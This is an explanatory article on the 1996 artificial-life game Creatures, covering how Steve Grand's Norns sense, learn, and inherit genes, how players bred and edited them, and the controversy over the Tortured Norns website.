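# Creatures (1996): how Steve Grand's Norns worked, and the dispute over torturing them

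## The game, its maker and what a Norn can sense and do

Creatures is a computer game in which the player raises small furry animals called Norns. Steve Grand, a self-taught British programmer, designed it, and the Cambridge company Millennium Interactive released it in Europe in November 1996. Every Norn has a simulated brain and body chemistry, both specified by its genome, which is a string of bytes. The game is a work of artificial life, the attempt to reproduce the processes of living things in software or machines. Most players looked after their Norns, but some tormented them and posted the results on websites, which led to a dispute over whether a Norn could suffer at all.

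### Raising a Norn

The player begins with a set of eggs and a world, Albia, seen from the side like a platform game. Grand, Cliff and Malhotra (1996) put its size at roughly fifteen screens by four in *Creatures*, their technical report on the game. The mouse pointer becomes a human hand, which the player uses to drop an egg into an incubator. The egg hatches into a baby that does not yet know how to eat. The player waves food in front of it, teaches it words by typing them, and rewards it with a stroke or punishes it with a slap. In the first game, clicking on the upper half of the body gave a stroke and clicking on the lower half gave a slap, and players easily confused the two. The makers of *Creatures 2*, the 1998 sequel, added an angel or a devil to the pointer to show which one a click would give.

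Many Norns die young. In *I bred a monster on my computer* (Moreton, 1996), the first two starved because they never learned to eat, and a third ran off into the undergrowth for good. Albia has poisonous plants, infections and a distillery where Norns can get drunk. It also has Grendels, a green, hostile species that hits Norns and passes on disease. A Norn that meets one may pick up the habit of hitting. The player can slap a Grendel away or get it to eat a deadly mushroom, but the program soon produces another. The player can also harm Norns. Toby Simpson, the game's producer, told Moreton that Norns slapped too often "stop learning, become frightened, run away from the hand".

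Mature Norns can mate (a long kissing noise, then a pop), and the female lays an egg whose genome mixes those of both parents. If nothing else kills a Norn, genes that switch on in old age may do so. Death is final, though the player can put up a gravestone with a picture on it. The Norns' lives affected even people who had expected to be immune. In *Nine hours to live in Eden*, a review of the sequel, Sharples (1998), a professor of educational technology, admitted to talking to the screen and to dreaming about a computer program for the first time.

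Published lifespans for Norns range from nine to forty hours, mostly because they describe different games. *The Creatures are coming*, an article The Independent published before the release, gives forty hours as the maximum for a Norn in the first game. In ordinary play, those Norns lived 10 to 15 hours. This roughly agrees with other timings. The Independent reported that Norns took an interest in the opposite sex at four to six hours, and Grand and colleagues put maturity about a third of the way through life, which would make a typical life 12 to 18 hours. Norns developed faster in Creatures 2, with a babyhood of 15 minutes and adolescence at about an hour and a half. Sharples gives their lifespan as nine hours, and the game's manual gives about ten. All these figures count only the time the program is running, because Norns are paused when the player closes it.

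### Grand's plan

In *About me*, Grand says he came to games more or less by accident. He trained as a primary school teacher but found that children terrified him. He built his first computer in 1978 and wrote word processors and spreadsheets for five-year-olds. When the educational software company he worked for broke up, he turned to games. Maxis, the company behind SimCity, published one of his games, about ancient Rome, in the United States and asked what else he had. The idea he offered eventually became Creatures.

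*Creatures 0* (Malkin, 2021), a report on a recovered MS-DOS prototype called Small Furry Creatures, dates the start of the project to 1992. It describes a game with a goal, in which the player trained a creature and guided it across a map to the end, unlike the open-ended game that was released. *From Creatures to Androids*, Simpson's interview with Jenkins (1998), says that work on the underlying systems began in 1993 but that the team did not develop the brain model until early 1995.

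A programmer can make an animal in a game eat by writing a rule that it eats when it is hungry and food is near. Grand wanted to program neurons, chemical reactions and genes together instead, and have eating result from how they interact. Grand (1997), in *Creatures*, wrote that there is "no such thing as half an organism" and asked why people build neural networks with no chemistry, or simulate genetics without a digestive system.

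A neural network is a set of simple units, the neurons, joined by connections. In a Norn each neuron holds a number that the program keeps recalculating, about twice a second if one goes by the processing load that Grand and colleagues give for a world of ten Norns. Each connection has a weight, another number, which sets how strongly activity in one neuron pushes the next one up or down. Suppose that one neuron is active when food is in view and another stands for eating. Raise the weight between them, and the Norn will eat more readily at the sight of food. Reinforcement is the adjustment of behaviour by its results: a good outcome makes the same action more likely next time in the same situation, a bad outcome less likely, and in a Norn this happens through changes to the weights. A stroke from the hand is the plainest case of positive reinforcement and a slap of negative. (The real wiring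 is less direct than this example, and the chemistry has a large say in what counts as a good outcome.)

Grand says of the Norns that "none of their behavior was programmed in". This is largely true of a Norn's choices but less true of its movements. Once the brain selects an action, the program runs a ready-made script to carry it out. Nobody specified in advance when a given Norn would act or on which object, but Grand and colleagues did have to configure a starting genome of about 320 interacting genes before the first Norn could do anything lifelike.

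### An outside opinion, and the competition

Millennium wanted someone to check its claim to have made artificial life, and asked Dave Cliff, a researcher in the field at the University of Sussex. Cliff told The Independent that he had not believed the claim at first, but changed his mind because every creature had its own neural network and could learn with it. Times Higher Education reported in October 1998 that he was impressed enough to join the project as a consultant. He is also the second author of the 1996 technical report, so he did not remain an independent judge. The report is fairly restrained, however. It describes Norns apparently cooperating over a ball, or chasing one another out of "unrequited love", but says it was very hard to establish how much of this was genuine and how much came from an observer's habit of seeing human motives in animals.

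They were more confident about what set the game apart from others on sale. SimLife, which Maxis released in 1993, let players watch over an ecosystem of plants, herbivores and carnivores, but it relied on cellular automata (grids of cells that change state by simple local rules) and made little use of animals that act independently. PF Magic's Dogz and Catz were more similar to Creatures. They were animated pets on the screen that a player could train to do simple tricks, but neither had a neural network laid out by genes, or a body chemistry. This comparison comes from people with a product to sell, but Creatures did work differently from these programs. The Tamagotchi craze reached Britain at about the same time. Simpson told Jenkins that comparing Creatures and the Tamagotchi was like comparing a microwave and a refrigerator, because both are kitchen appliances but the similarity ends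 there.

### Release, sales and what became of it

Warner Interactive released the game on 11 November 1996, though The Independent had expected it in September. Mindscape published it in North America in July 1997. Sales were good but slower than forecast. Warner had expected to sell half a million copies in Britain and Europe before the American launch, but worldwide sales were only nearing 400,000 in February 1998. Mindscape had sold 100,000 by November 1997 and, in a press release that MobyGames reproduces, expected to pass 200,000 by the end of that year. Times Higher Education gave a total of 600,000 in October 1998. Salon's *The emotional machine* (2002) gives a figure of one million, but this counts people who had played the game, not copies sold.

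CyberLife was at first Millennium's label for its artificial-life techniques. Sony bought Millennium's conventional games business, and the people working on Creatures carried on as Cyberlife Technology, later renamed Creature Labs. They released Creatures 2 in September 1998, with a working food chain and about twice as many genes per Norn, and Creatures 3, which takes place on a spaceship, in November 1999. Two games for young children followed in 2000. Docking Station, a free add-on that let Norns travel between players' computers over the internet, came out in 2001. Creature Labs closed in March 2003, and another company, Gameware Development, bought the rights. The main games have been on Steam since December 2021.

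Grand later built a robot called Lucy, and in 2011 he raised more than $50,000 from the public for new artificial animals, according to How We Get To Next's *The Brain in the Machine*. That work has become a game called Phantasia. By March 2026 it had reached version 0.0.3, which Grand announced to members in Phantasia's *Hotfix(es)*. He wrote on the Phantasia site that the game's creatures still had trouble learning to eat.

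### Senses, attention and words

A Norn has simulated sight, hearing and touch, all of them simplified. The program already knows where every object is. When an object is in the Norn's line of sight and the Norn's eyes are pointed towards it, the program switches on the neuron that represents that class of object, without simulating optics or processing an image. Hearing is a little more physical, because sounds fade with distance and are muffled by anything between the source and the Norn. Grand and colleagues call these methods "semi-symbolic" and point out that neural network research commonly used such approximations.

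Norns therefore distinguish objects only coarsely. The manual for Creatures 2 warns that they understand only categories, so cheese and honey both count as processed food, and a ball and a toy car are both toys. The player can check an object's category by holding the hand over it.

A Norn also deals with one object at a time. Each class of object has a cell in one group of neurons, which fires when a stimulus arrives from such an object, and a partner cell in a second group, which adds up those signals over time by strength and frequency. The partner cells suppress one another, so that one wins. The Norn's gaze then locks on to the winning object, and whatever the Norn does next, it does to that object. Waving the hand in front of a Norn gets its attention because the movement keeps sending signals until the hand's cell wins. Grand and colleagues adopted the mechanism because a brain that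 handles only one object at a time needs much less computation, and the whole game had to run in real time on a home computer of 1996 (a 66 MHz 486 was enough).

The phrases a Norn learns also consist of a verb and an object, such as "eat food". To teach a noun, the player waits until the Norn is looking at something and types the word, usually several times. Actions are harder to point at, so Albia contains a teaching computer that shows pictures of them with the matching verbs, and Norns like to play with it. Once a Norn knows "yes" and "no", the player can use these words instead of stroking or slapping it. If a Norn ignores an order, the manual for Creatures 2 recommends slapping it, repeating the order and rewarding it when it obeys. Norns learn words from each other too. Since players could email their Norns to one another, Grand and colleagues thought dialects might emerge as the animals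 moved between machines.

A Norn has only sixteen neurons for its possible actions, which include "activate it", "deactivate it" and "walk west", where "it" is always the object that has the Norn's attention. Much of the variety comes from the objects, because each has its own script for what happens when a creature uses it. Activating a shower cools a hot Norn and makes it less tired but sleepier, while activating a lift button brings the lift. Because there is only one "it", a Norn cannot represent using one object on another. The Independent reported that the Norns of 1996 could not use tools, though Millennium hoped to change that.

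## How a Norn's brain, chemistry and genes work

The action neurons are the last stage of the Norn's brain, which has about 1,000 neurons and 5,000 connections according to Grand and colleagues. The brain is divided into nine groups of neurons called lobes, and all the neurons in a lobe share the same settings. Most lobes are small and deal with sight, words, attention or the Norn's drives. A drive is a need such as hunger, fear or the avoidance of pain, stored as the level of a simulated chemical. Bryson (1996), in *Alife game*, counted "13 or so" drives after a long talk with one of the developers. A Norn chooses its actions mainly with three lobes, which Grand and colleagues call perception, concept and decision.

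### From a situation to an action

In the blog post *Mucking About with Norn Brains* (2016), a player watched these lobes at work in a newly hatched Norn. The player paused the game every couple of seconds to note which neurons were active, then opened a saved copy of the brain to see what those neurons connected to. The Norn was bored, hungry and standing near a toy top, which she kept pushing.

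The perception lobe collects about 128 signals from the Norn's senses and drives. The four that mattered here were boredom, hunger, attention on a toy, and the toy being near.

These signals go on to the concept lobe, which has 640 cells. Each cell has only a few inputs and fires only when all of them are firing. Its output is the sum of those inputs, so a very hungry Norn produces a stronger signal than a slightly hungry one. The blogger found three relevant cells: one for being bored and near a toy, one for being hungry and near a toy, and one for being bored and near whatever had the Norn's attention.

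Concept cells connect to the decision lobe, where each cell stands for an action. A decision cell adds signals from excitatory connections to its current state and subtracts signals from inhibitory ones. Its state also drifts back towards a resting level, faster the further it is from rest, so signals in quick succession add up but old ones fade. Whenever a different decision cell becomes the strongest, the program starts the script for that cell's action.

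In the newborn, all three concept cells had excitatory connections to the "push" cell. For example, if these hypothetically added 20, 15 and 10 to the cell's value and an inhibitory connection subtracted 5, the value would rise by 40. The Norn would then push the top if no other action ended up with a higher value.

The published counts of these parts differ a little. Grand and colleagues give a maximum of four inputs for a concept cell, but both *Mucking About with Norn Brains* and the Creatures Wiki give three. The brain in the released game has 952 neurons, and four of its sixteen decision cells have no action attached. Grand and colleagues wrote before the launch and rounded their figures, which may explain most of the differences.

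The concept lobe has only 640 cells, too few to record every possible situation, because its 128 inputs taken up to four at a time give about 11 million combinations. The cells start with random wiring and then attach to patterns that actually occur.

This arrangement also lets a Norn generalise. If a new situation has features A, B, C and D, any cell the Norn already has for D alone, or for A, B and D, will fire and favour whatever worked before, even if the Norn has never met all four features together. A cell for B, C, D and E does not fire, because E is missing. If the new situation is an exception, a cell for the full combination can learn that separately. Because a concept cell adds up its inputs, the more specific cell usually fires more strongly than the general ones and can come to outweigh them.

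Generalising can cause mistakes, as it did in the newborn's brain. She was hungry when playing with the top relieved her boredom, so the cell for "hungry and near a toy" also came to favour pushing, though hunger had nothing to do with the top. The blogger stopped soon afterwards, so it's unclear whether the mistake would have faded. The evidence also comes from only one Norn, and the blogger had to infer which perception neuron was which.

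### Learning from drives

Two chemicals, Reward and Punishment, change the connections. Neither comes straight from the outside world. When a Norn uses an object, the object's script releases other chemicals that raise or lower the Norn's drives, and Grand and colleagues give two reactions for what follows:

DriveRaiser → Drive + Punishment

DriveReducer + Drive → Reward

Reward strengthens excitatory connections and Punishment strengthens inhibitory ones. Punishment therefore builds up an opposing connection without erasing what a Norn has learned to like, so the same situation can excite and inhibit an action at once.

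The second reaction uses up some of the drive, so the reward from a meal depends on how hungry the Norn is. Suppose a piece of food contains 80 units of hunger reducer and the chemicals react one for one. If the Norn's hunger is at 200, all 80 units react and produce 80 units of Reward, but if it is at 10, only 10 units react and produce 10 units of Reward.

On these figures alone, a full Norn would still get a small reward from eating and would slowly learn to keep doing it. A side effect can change that. Suppose the meal also raises sleepiness by 20 units, which produces 20 units of Punishment. Eating then gives the hungry Norn a net reward of 60 and the full one a net punishment of 10. Grand and colleagues write that actions in general can be rewarding or punishing on balance, depending on the Norn's state, and conclude that Norns learn to eat when hungry but not when full.

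A slap from the hand releases a chemical that, through the first reaction, raises the pain drive and produces Punishment. If the Norn was eating a weed at the time, Punishment strengthens the inhibitory connections between the active concept cells and the decision cell for eating, which in this game is the "push" cell. Those connections then suppress "push" the next time the Norn is near a weed. Some of the same concept cells may also fire near good food, so a badly timed slap can discourage a useful habit too. Under these reactions, pain that fades on its own brings no Reward, because Reward requires a reducer.

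In Creatures 3, slapping a creature stops most unwanted behaviour but also makes it more likely to run from whatever it is looking at, according to *Even in a Very Simple Life Form Behavioral Analysis is too Simple* (2007).

Norns show operant conditioning, in which an animal learns from the results of its own actions. *My Thoughts On Norn Torture* (2011), a post on the same player's blog, argues that they lack classical conditioning, in which one stimulus comes to trigger the response to another, as when Pavlov's dogs salivated at a bell. This is odd, according to the post, because classical conditioning is the more basic of the two in real animals. The 1996 design fits this account, since Reward and Punishment act on the connections between situations and actions. Grand and colleagues describe no way for a harmless object to start raising the fear chemical because it had appeared before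 a slap.

Rewards often arrive late. A Norn might press a lift button, ride up and only then find food. Every connection into the decision lobe therefore has a susceptibility, a number that controls how much Reward or Punishment can change it. Susceptibility rises when the connection is carrying a signal to a decision cell that is also firing, then decays. If it halved every two seconds, a choice made four seconds before the meal would get a quarter of the credit of an immediate one. Anything the Norn did shortly before the reward gets a share, because the program doesn't work out which action caused it.

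### Remembering and forgetting

One bad experience should put a Norn off at once, but perhaps not for life. Each connection therefore has a short-term weight, S, which scales the signals passing through it, and a long-term weight, L, which serves as the resting level for S. Reward or Punishment makes S jump. The two weights then move towards each other, S quickly and L slowly. Grand and colleagues describe this in words, but it can be written as:

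S ← S + a(L − S)

L ← L + b(S − L)

Here a is larger than b, and both lines use the values from the previous step. If L starts at 100 and a slap pushes S to 180, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.02 (also invented figures), then after one step S has dropped to 164 and L has risen to 101.6. After ten steps they are about 113 and 107, and both settle near 107. The Norn avoids the action strongly at first, and about an eleventh of the shock remains after settling. Ten such slaps, with time to settle after each, would raise the weight to about 173.

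Creatures 3 handled this balance less well. *Peeking inside the mind of a norn* (2025) reports that with the game's original genome, new learning constantly overwrote the old, which sometimes left Norns confused. Players later edited the genome so that Norns added new experience to what they already knew.

In the first game, each decision cell has 128 excitatory and 128 inhibitory connections, far too few to reach all 640 concept cells with both kinds. Repeated reinforcement raises a connection's strength, which is separate from its weights, and disuse lowers it. When the strength reaches zero, the connection detaches and attaches to another cell in the same source lobe. Concept cells lose their inputs in a similar way, and a cell becomes free for a new pattern once all its connections have lost their strength. A chemical feedback loop is meant to keep some cells free without disconnecting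 the useful ones.

Grand and colleagues also built a mechanism in which concept cells competed to represent a pattern, but it caused problems and they left it disconnected. They had hoped to find a more general rule for moving connections but ran out of time.

### Chemistry

The chemistry that carries Reward and Punishment runs through the Norn's whole body. It has up to 256 chemicals, each just an identifying number with a concentration. A chemical's effects depend entirely on the reactions, emitters and receptors in the Norn's genes.

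A reaction turns one or two chemicals into others, and a gene sets the proportions and speed. A chemical can also decay. *A brief primer on the difference between Albians and Phantasians*, a forum post by foggygoofball, describes how these half-lives and reaction rates together change the strength of a Norn's drives, and so its behaviour. The design rules out only reactions that make something from nothing.

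An emitter reads a number somewhere in the Norn, such as the activity of a neuron, and releases a chemical accordingly. A receptor does the reverse, setting a number according to the level of a chemical. For example, Norns from the Life Kit, an add-on for the first game, have a receptor that records how much glycogen, the long-term store of energy, is in the body. An emitter reads that record and releases more of the hunger chemical as the glycogen runs down. Hunger raises the signal in the brain, the Norn eats, and the store fills up again, without any line of code linking an empty stomach to eating.

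Grand and his colleagues included some of the chemistry because customers would expect it. They admit that a digital organism doesn't need a metabolism, but they gave Norns a simple one that turns starch into glucose, which is either stored as glycogen or broken down to release energy. Plants and bacteria can introduce toxins. The bacteria also mutate from one generation to the next and carry antigens, to which Norns respond by making antibodies.

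### Genes and instincts

Genes specify nearly all the parts described so far. A Norn has about 320 genes on a single chromosome, separated by markers. A few set outward features such as hair colour, but most build a part such as a lobe or a receptor. There is no gene for courage or resistance to disease.

*Genetics Discussion* (2011), a blog post, prints one of the genes for a lobe. Its State-Variable Rule (SVRule), the short expression that computes a neuron's state, is "state PLUS type0 PLUS type1", so the neuron keeps its old state and adds the signals from two classes of connection. In Wood Norns, a player-made breed, the rule ends after "type0", so the second class of signal has no effect on the lobe. The same entry shows that the gene switches on in the embryo and that copying errors may duplicate or mutate it.

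At mating, the program cuts and splices the parents' chromosomes at the boundaries between genes, so the young get whole genes from either parent. Genes that lie close together tend to be inherited together. Norns have only one chromosome, so they have no dominant or recessive genes. Each Norn carries the instructions for both sexes but uses only those for its own, so a daughter can pass on a male trait from her father.

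The splicing sometimes leaves a gene out or copies it twice. The program also makes a few random changes inside genes. Duplication matters for evolution because one copy can change while the other keeps its original function. Flags at the head of each gene can prevent any of these errors, and the designers used them to protect essential genes.

A mutation may leave a Norn unable to see or digest food, but it won't crash the game, because any byte other than a gene marker can take any of its 256 values and every possible SVRule is valid. Genes also carry a switch-on time. The program rescans the genome at intervals as the Norn ages, which is how puberty and the fatal genes of old age take effect.

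Instincts are also genes, each of which names a situation, an action and a chemical, usually Reward or Punishment. While the Norn sleeps, the program plays the situation and action through its brain and releases the chemical, so that the connection between them forms through the ordinary learning process. *Peeking inside the mind of a norn* reports that in the later games this happens every five seconds during a dream, and that unhatched Norns dream too.

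The first Norns had 19 instincts. Eleven rewarded a Norn for doing what the player had told it to do, so much of their obedience was inborn. Another favoured eating when hungry, but it only adjusted some weights, and Moreton's first two Norns starved anyway.

Players have tested how much instincts and learning each contribute by removing them. Creatures 3 Norns without instincts were blank slates and needed a lot of human help, especially with lifts. In Creatures 2, players produced Socrates, a Norn who could not learn and relied on instinct and the player's guidance. Through her, they discovered that learning was also broken in that game's standard Norns. This is a reason to be careful with reports of clever Norns, since a Norn with good instincts and an attentive owner can seem to be learning when it isn't.

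### How much there is to it

Grand and colleagues call their model of the brain "not an ambitious one" and its reinforcement "primitively Behaviorist", meaning that the model links situations to actions by reward and punishment and does little else. They present no experiments, and their evidence that Norns learn is their observation that the creatures "do indeed appear to". They describe the project as engineering and write that "sales figures will be our results".

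Other researchers disagreed about how impressive this was. Bryson, who was working on AI at Edinburgh, thought Creatures looked like the kind of platform "everyone talks about having", because it combined evolution, a neural network and chemical drives. Bruce Blumberg, who ran the Synthetic Characters group at the MIT Media Lab, suspected that there was "less to Creatures than meets the eye". *Creatures and Os and Frosh, oh my!*, an essay by a student about to join the lab, reports his remark but gives no reasons for it. The essay also points out that, because a Norn's categories are so coarse, no amount of training will teach it to eat carrots and leave cake alone.

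Dickinson and Balleine, two psychologists who study learning in rats, made a more precise criticism in *Causal cognition and goal-directed action* (2000). They wrote that Norns seem to pursue goals but are really "habit machines", responding in learned ways to particular stimuli. They count an action as goal-directed only if it is sensitive to both whether it still produces its result and how much the animal currently values that result.

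A Norn does badly on the second part. Suppose it has learned to push a food dispenser when hungry, and the same food later makes it ill when it is away from the dispenser. An animal that pushed the dispenser in order to get the food would push less at the next opportunity. The Norn's connections record how rewarding pushing has been in that situation but not what it produced, so the Norn would keep pushing until it was punished at the dispenser itself, unless learning from the illness carried over through shared concept cells. Its habit of eating only when hungry looks purposeful because hunger is one of the brain's inputs.

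Grand has since tried to build a more capable brain for the creatures in Phantasia. In a reply to foggygoofball, he explained that a hungry creature there should be able to set itself the goal of eating and break that down into smaller goals, such as returning to where it last saw food. A Norn's hunger can only make it more likely to take certain actions on whatever object it is attending to.

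## What players did: breeding, genetic engineering and the torture websites

Players could save a Norn to a file and send it to someone else, who could load it into another copy of Albia. According to Millennium, every copy of the game came with eggs whose genomes no other copy shared, so players who wanted new genes had a reason to swap Norns. GameSpot's *Mindscape Brings Creatures to the US* reported at the American launch in 1997 that owners could expect to breed smarter, faster and healthier Norns this way.

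Some players shared genomes as well as living Norns. The downloads for the blog post *seven genetic mutations* (2015) contain a Norn's genome, notes on its genes and, if the Norn is still alive, the exported Norn itself. A genome alone produces a newborn that has learned nothing, whereas an exported Norn keeps the words it knows and the chemicals in its blood, so anyone who downloads one also gets the effects of how its last owner treated it.

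### How many Norns there were

Players met on their own websites and on alt.games.creatures, a newsgroup (a type of public discussion board older than the web). Sharples put the number of sites at more than 400 in October 1998 and reported that over 40 per cent of players were female. Times Higher Education reported that the game's website got about 500,000 hits a week at the time. A hit was a request for a single file, so a page with ten pictures could produce eleven hits, and there were far fewer visitors than hits. The players' sites had advice, stories and Norns for adoption. According to the arts festival Ars Electronica, there was also an online burial plot for dead Norns.

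Nobody counted the Norns, but Cliff and Grand (1999), in *The Creatures Global Digital Ecosystem*, estimated that up to five million might exist, based on 500,000 copies sold by the middle of 1998, or ten Norns per copy. Before the launch, Grand and colleagues had assumed five to ten per player, and ten was about as many as a typical computer could run before the game slowed down. At five per copy, the total would be half as large, and it would be lower still if some owners had stopped playing.

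Grand and colleagues had also hoped that this population would be useful to science. They expected Norns in the same area to vary little, but thought that comparing countries might reveal separate lines of evolution, which the company could monitor if it chose. Most of the evidence on how Norns evolved comes instead from players' reports about their own animals.

### Breeding, hacking and the Genetics Kit

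At first, players could change Norns only by choosing which ones mated. According to Fanlore, a wiki about fan communities, four players interviewed by Wired in 1997 prized Norns with unusual colours and many brain lobes. A duplicated gene could supply an extra lobe, but this alone wouldn't make a Norn cleverer, because a lobe affects behaviour only if other parts of the brain take signals from it. The four players also credited Rob Sedgebeer, who ran a site called The Creatures Exchange, with the first cross between a Norn and a Grendel, which Cyberlife had said was impossible. Grendels in the first game are born infertile, so the cross presumably required more than letting the two mate.

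Other players wanted to read the genome itself. *Loading World*, Mackie's 2009 doctoral thesis on evolutionary computer games, describes the Norn Genome Project, in which players tried to work out the genetic code before the company released it. In a 1997 newsgroup post, reproduced in a later thread called *are they alive*, Grand told players that his Norns were "clearly in safe hands", even if some of the players had a taste for "barely ethical recombinant DNA research".

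Cyberlife later sold an editor, the Genetics Kit, which eventually became free. Alan Zucconi, who made a short documentary about the game's AI, writes that the kit gave players full control over the genome, including the structure of the brain. A player could open a gene, change the speed of a chemical reaction or the situation an instinct refers to, and hatch a Norn with the edited gene.

Players could change Albia as well. Its objects run on CAOS, a scripting language that is hard to read because it refers to nearly everything by number. One of Zucconi's examples is a single line that injects a Norn with 255 units of chemical 66, progesterone, which helps a pregnancy progress. Another example creates a complete toy, places it under the Norn garden and defines what happens when a creature activates, hits, picks up or drops it. Pushing the toy plays an animation and a sound, pulling it makes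 it jump, and both give the creature a stimulus. Add-on objects like this are called COBs, and the first game had a built-in injector for them. Since Norns learn from how objects affect their drives, a badly designed COB could teach them bad habits.

With these tools, players made Norns that breeding alone would have been very unlikely to produce. Mackie mentions "mernorns", which have fish tails and live in the ocean, and Norns in Star Trek uniforms. For the community's 2017 festival, a player called CeruleanSilver designed Orchid Norns, which get some or all of their energy from heat and sunlight, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Artificial life finds a way*. The game's makers never planned for photosynthesis, but CeruleanSilver could add it through the genes without changing the program, building on chloroplasts that another player, Dragoler, had developed for an earlier breed.

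Cyberlife tried to use this expertise in 1997, when it hired a player known as slink to help design the genome for Creatures 2. According to Fanlore, she disagreed with the company's changes and quit two weeks before her contract ended. The Norns in the finished game could become infertile or be too stupid to eat, and their genes for walking uphill and downhill were swapped. slink released a fix one day before Cyberlife released its own. She then accused the company of deriving its update from hers, according to Creatures Wiki, and Cyberlife answered that it owned the game, the genetics editor and anything players derived from them.

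Players still disagree about what was wrong with that genome. In a Reddit discussion that SplurgyA started, one player recalled the problem as too much Reward. By this account, the chemical was still in a Norn's blood after it had moved on to something else, so the Norn learned to repeat the wrong action. This is only a recollection, but it fits how Norns assign credit for a late reward.

### Immortals, runaways and wolflings

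Cliff and Grand's 1999 paper is one of the sources that report Norns becoming immortal through extremely efficient digestion. In the first game, the gene that kills Norns at a set age is off by default, according to *Creatures 1* (2011), a post by a player puzzled that the Norns in one world wouldn't die. Old Norns can still waste away because they stop absorbing some nutrients, but a Norn that gets far more than usual out of each meal can probably make up for that.

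By 1997, breeders had at least two nearly immortal lines, the "Highlander" and the "Sweet". Long life may not be good for a population of Norns, because a world has room for only about ten. Each one that stays alive takes the place of a younger one, so new combinations of genes appear more slowly. The same players described a breed that was completely paralysed and starved. Without a player's help, a mutation like that should disappear with the first Norn that has it.

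Lis Morris designed the Boney Grendels to run away if the player spanks them, according to Creatures Wiki. An ordinary creature has to learn to avoid the hand, but a designer can make the reaction inborn. In the first game, a creature's brain has a neuron that fires when it has been slapped, and running away is one of its possible actions. An instinct gene that pairs the two with Reward would train the creature while it slept, so that it would run from its first slap. Morris may have done it differently, but if a creature had this kind of gene, running from a slap would not show that an earlier owner had mistreated it.

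The best evidence on inheritance comes from players who compared a Norn's genes with the originals. In *all aboard mutation express* (2021), a player bred mernorns and got a son, Pippin, with the arms of a Grendel. The comparison listed eleven mutated genes. One accounted for the arms and seven for changes in colouring, but for another the player could find no difference. Pippin's brother Gandalf looked normal but was the less healthy of the two. He collapsed with stars around his head, and collapsed again after the player revived him with emergency injections.

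*seven genetic mutations* describes a subtler change, in a Norn named Hat. A gene for the concept lobe has a "winner takes all" setting, which lets only the strongest neuron in the lobe send a signal. It is normally off, but in Hat it was on. Norns generalise by combining the signals of several concept cells, so Hat should have acted on the single best match to his situation and ignored the rest. The comparison shows that the gene changed, but this effect on his behaviour is a prediction from the design, and testing it would take an experiment.

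The game is well suited to such experiments, because a player could hatch the original and the mutated genome many times in copies of the same world and compare the results. But the reports mostly follow single animals or families, in worlds where the owner was feeding, teaching and medicating them.

In a wolfling run, the player leaves the Norns to live or die on their own, often with the game running at high speed, which Mackie describes as a way to get through many generations quickly. A Norn with poor instincts, which may survive in ordinary play because the player waves food at it, probably starves without passing on its genes. Players on the fan site Creatures Caves discuss which breeds make a run easier, harder or impossible.

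These runs are also entertainment. Creatures Caves advertised one for the 2022 festival with 19 places, four teams, a scoring system and a live stream, and compared it to the television show Survivor. The teams differed in the type of breed their Norns resembled, but entrants could choose the genetics freely, so a team's win would have shown very little about which breed had better genes.

Selection also favours traits that help Norns survive and reproduce in their particular world, and intelligence may not be one of them. After a few hours with the Orchid Norns, the writer for Rock Paper Shotgun had accidentally bred "immortal, asexual, photosynthetic idiots" with tiny heads. The description is more a joke than a finding, but the result is plausible. A Norn that lives on sunlight doesn't need to learn to eat, so selection does little to preserve that ability.

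In SplurgyA's discussion, one player remembered Norns dying of heart failure just after birth and blamed inbreeding. Inbreeding harms real animals largely because the young inherit the same faulty recessive gene from both parents, which can't have happened here because Norns have no recessive genes. But a harmful mutation could still have spread by chance among a few relatives until no healthy version of the gene was left. Breeding with another player's Norn would have been the obvious remedy.

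Players were still exchanging Norns long after the company closed. In September 2022 they began testing a new fan-made server for sending them over the internet, and in March 2023 one player opened a livestreamed world to which anyone could send a creature. The community was still active in May 2026.

### Tortured Norns

Sharples warned in his 1998 review that Creatures would not "remain a charming utopia" once adolescents could play god with it. By then, one player was already offering abused Norns for download. Grand had foreseen something like this in his early notes for the game, which Creatures Wiki quotes. They describe a product that a father could teach football, a granny could dress up and a thoroughly nasty person could butcher.

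The episode began when someone using the name NornAbuse posted on alt.games.creatures, claiming to love beating Norns for no reason. The post drew angry replies. Another player, who took the name AntiNorn, thought it was an obvious attempt to provoke people. He wondered what would happen if someone put up a whole website of abused Norns, with pictures and the Norns themselves to download, so he made one called Tortured Norns on the web host GeoCities. He meant to take it down after a few days but kept it going because the response was so large.

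Most of this comes from an interview with AntiNorn that Mark Frauenfelder published in Wired in 1998 and later reprinted in *The Norn Torturer*. The interview probably dates from early that year, because Frauenfelder mentions that he had written about Norn breeders a couple of weeks before, and Fanlore dates that article to 1997. AntiNorn described himself as a man in his late twenties who was serving in the US Navy and had played Creatures for a little over a year.

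The first Norn he offered was a female called Slave. Creatures Wiki records that she had learned to call the hand "God", had a genetic alcohol problem and carried a high level of the poison glycotoxin in her blood. Players who imported her could save her only by injecting a large amount of glycogen, the body's store of energy, and watching the level afterwards.

This treatment did not change her genes. The poison in her blood would have affected only Slave, but her young could inherit the drinking, and about half of them would have if a single gene was responsible. To stop it spreading, players had to edit the gene or keep her from mating. Other Norns could also have learned her name for the hand by hearing it. AntiNorn claimed that almost every Norn lover had imported Slave and unknowingly bred drunken children from her, and he mocked them for torturing generations of newborns. He had good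 reason to exaggerate, and there are no download figures to check his claim against.

He later added more Norns, along with COBs for harming them. A few other people started similar sites, which got less attention.

AntiNorn began receiving hostile emails almost as soon as he announced the site. Some were death threats, including one from a sender who proposed to treat him roughly as he treated Norns. He told Frauenfelder that he found most of the hate mail funny but was disturbed by how many of the threats came from children aged 12 to 16. It is unclear how he knew their ages.

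Others formed a protest group called Equal Rights For Norns, and several players tried to have the site taken down for breaking the host's rules. When interviewed, AntiNorn said that neither GeoCities nor CyberLife had contacted him.

A player known as Eagle Woman, who coordinated a site called the Creatures-United Tribe, only wanted Tortured Norns removed from the Worldwide Norn Association webring, a chain of linked sites that visitors could click through. She worried that children would come across it that way, which she called "emotional child abuse". She started a petition and collected about 60 signatures, but the ring's owner kept the site in. AntiNorn thought the petition did poorly because some of her supporters presented it as an attempt to remove him from the web altogether. He added that Eagle Woman had never written to him, and that he would probably have left the ring if she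 had asked.

Several players downloaded the abused Norns, nursed them back to health and offered them for adoption on their own sites. Mackie compares these adoption agencies to child protection services. AntiNorn seems to have got on well with some of the rescuers. He said they had learned genetics and COB-making to help his Norns, and that he had learned a few things from them too.

When Frauenfelder asked him why he did it, he gave several reasons. He wanted to see how people would react, and he found it fascinating to be the villain. He said that he enjoyed torturing Norns, though he also enjoyed breeding, teaching and rehabilitating them. He thought that 95 per cent of Creatures sites were "cutesy", that players had exhausted the nurturing side of the game, and that bored breeders needed a challenge. Players did take up the challenge.

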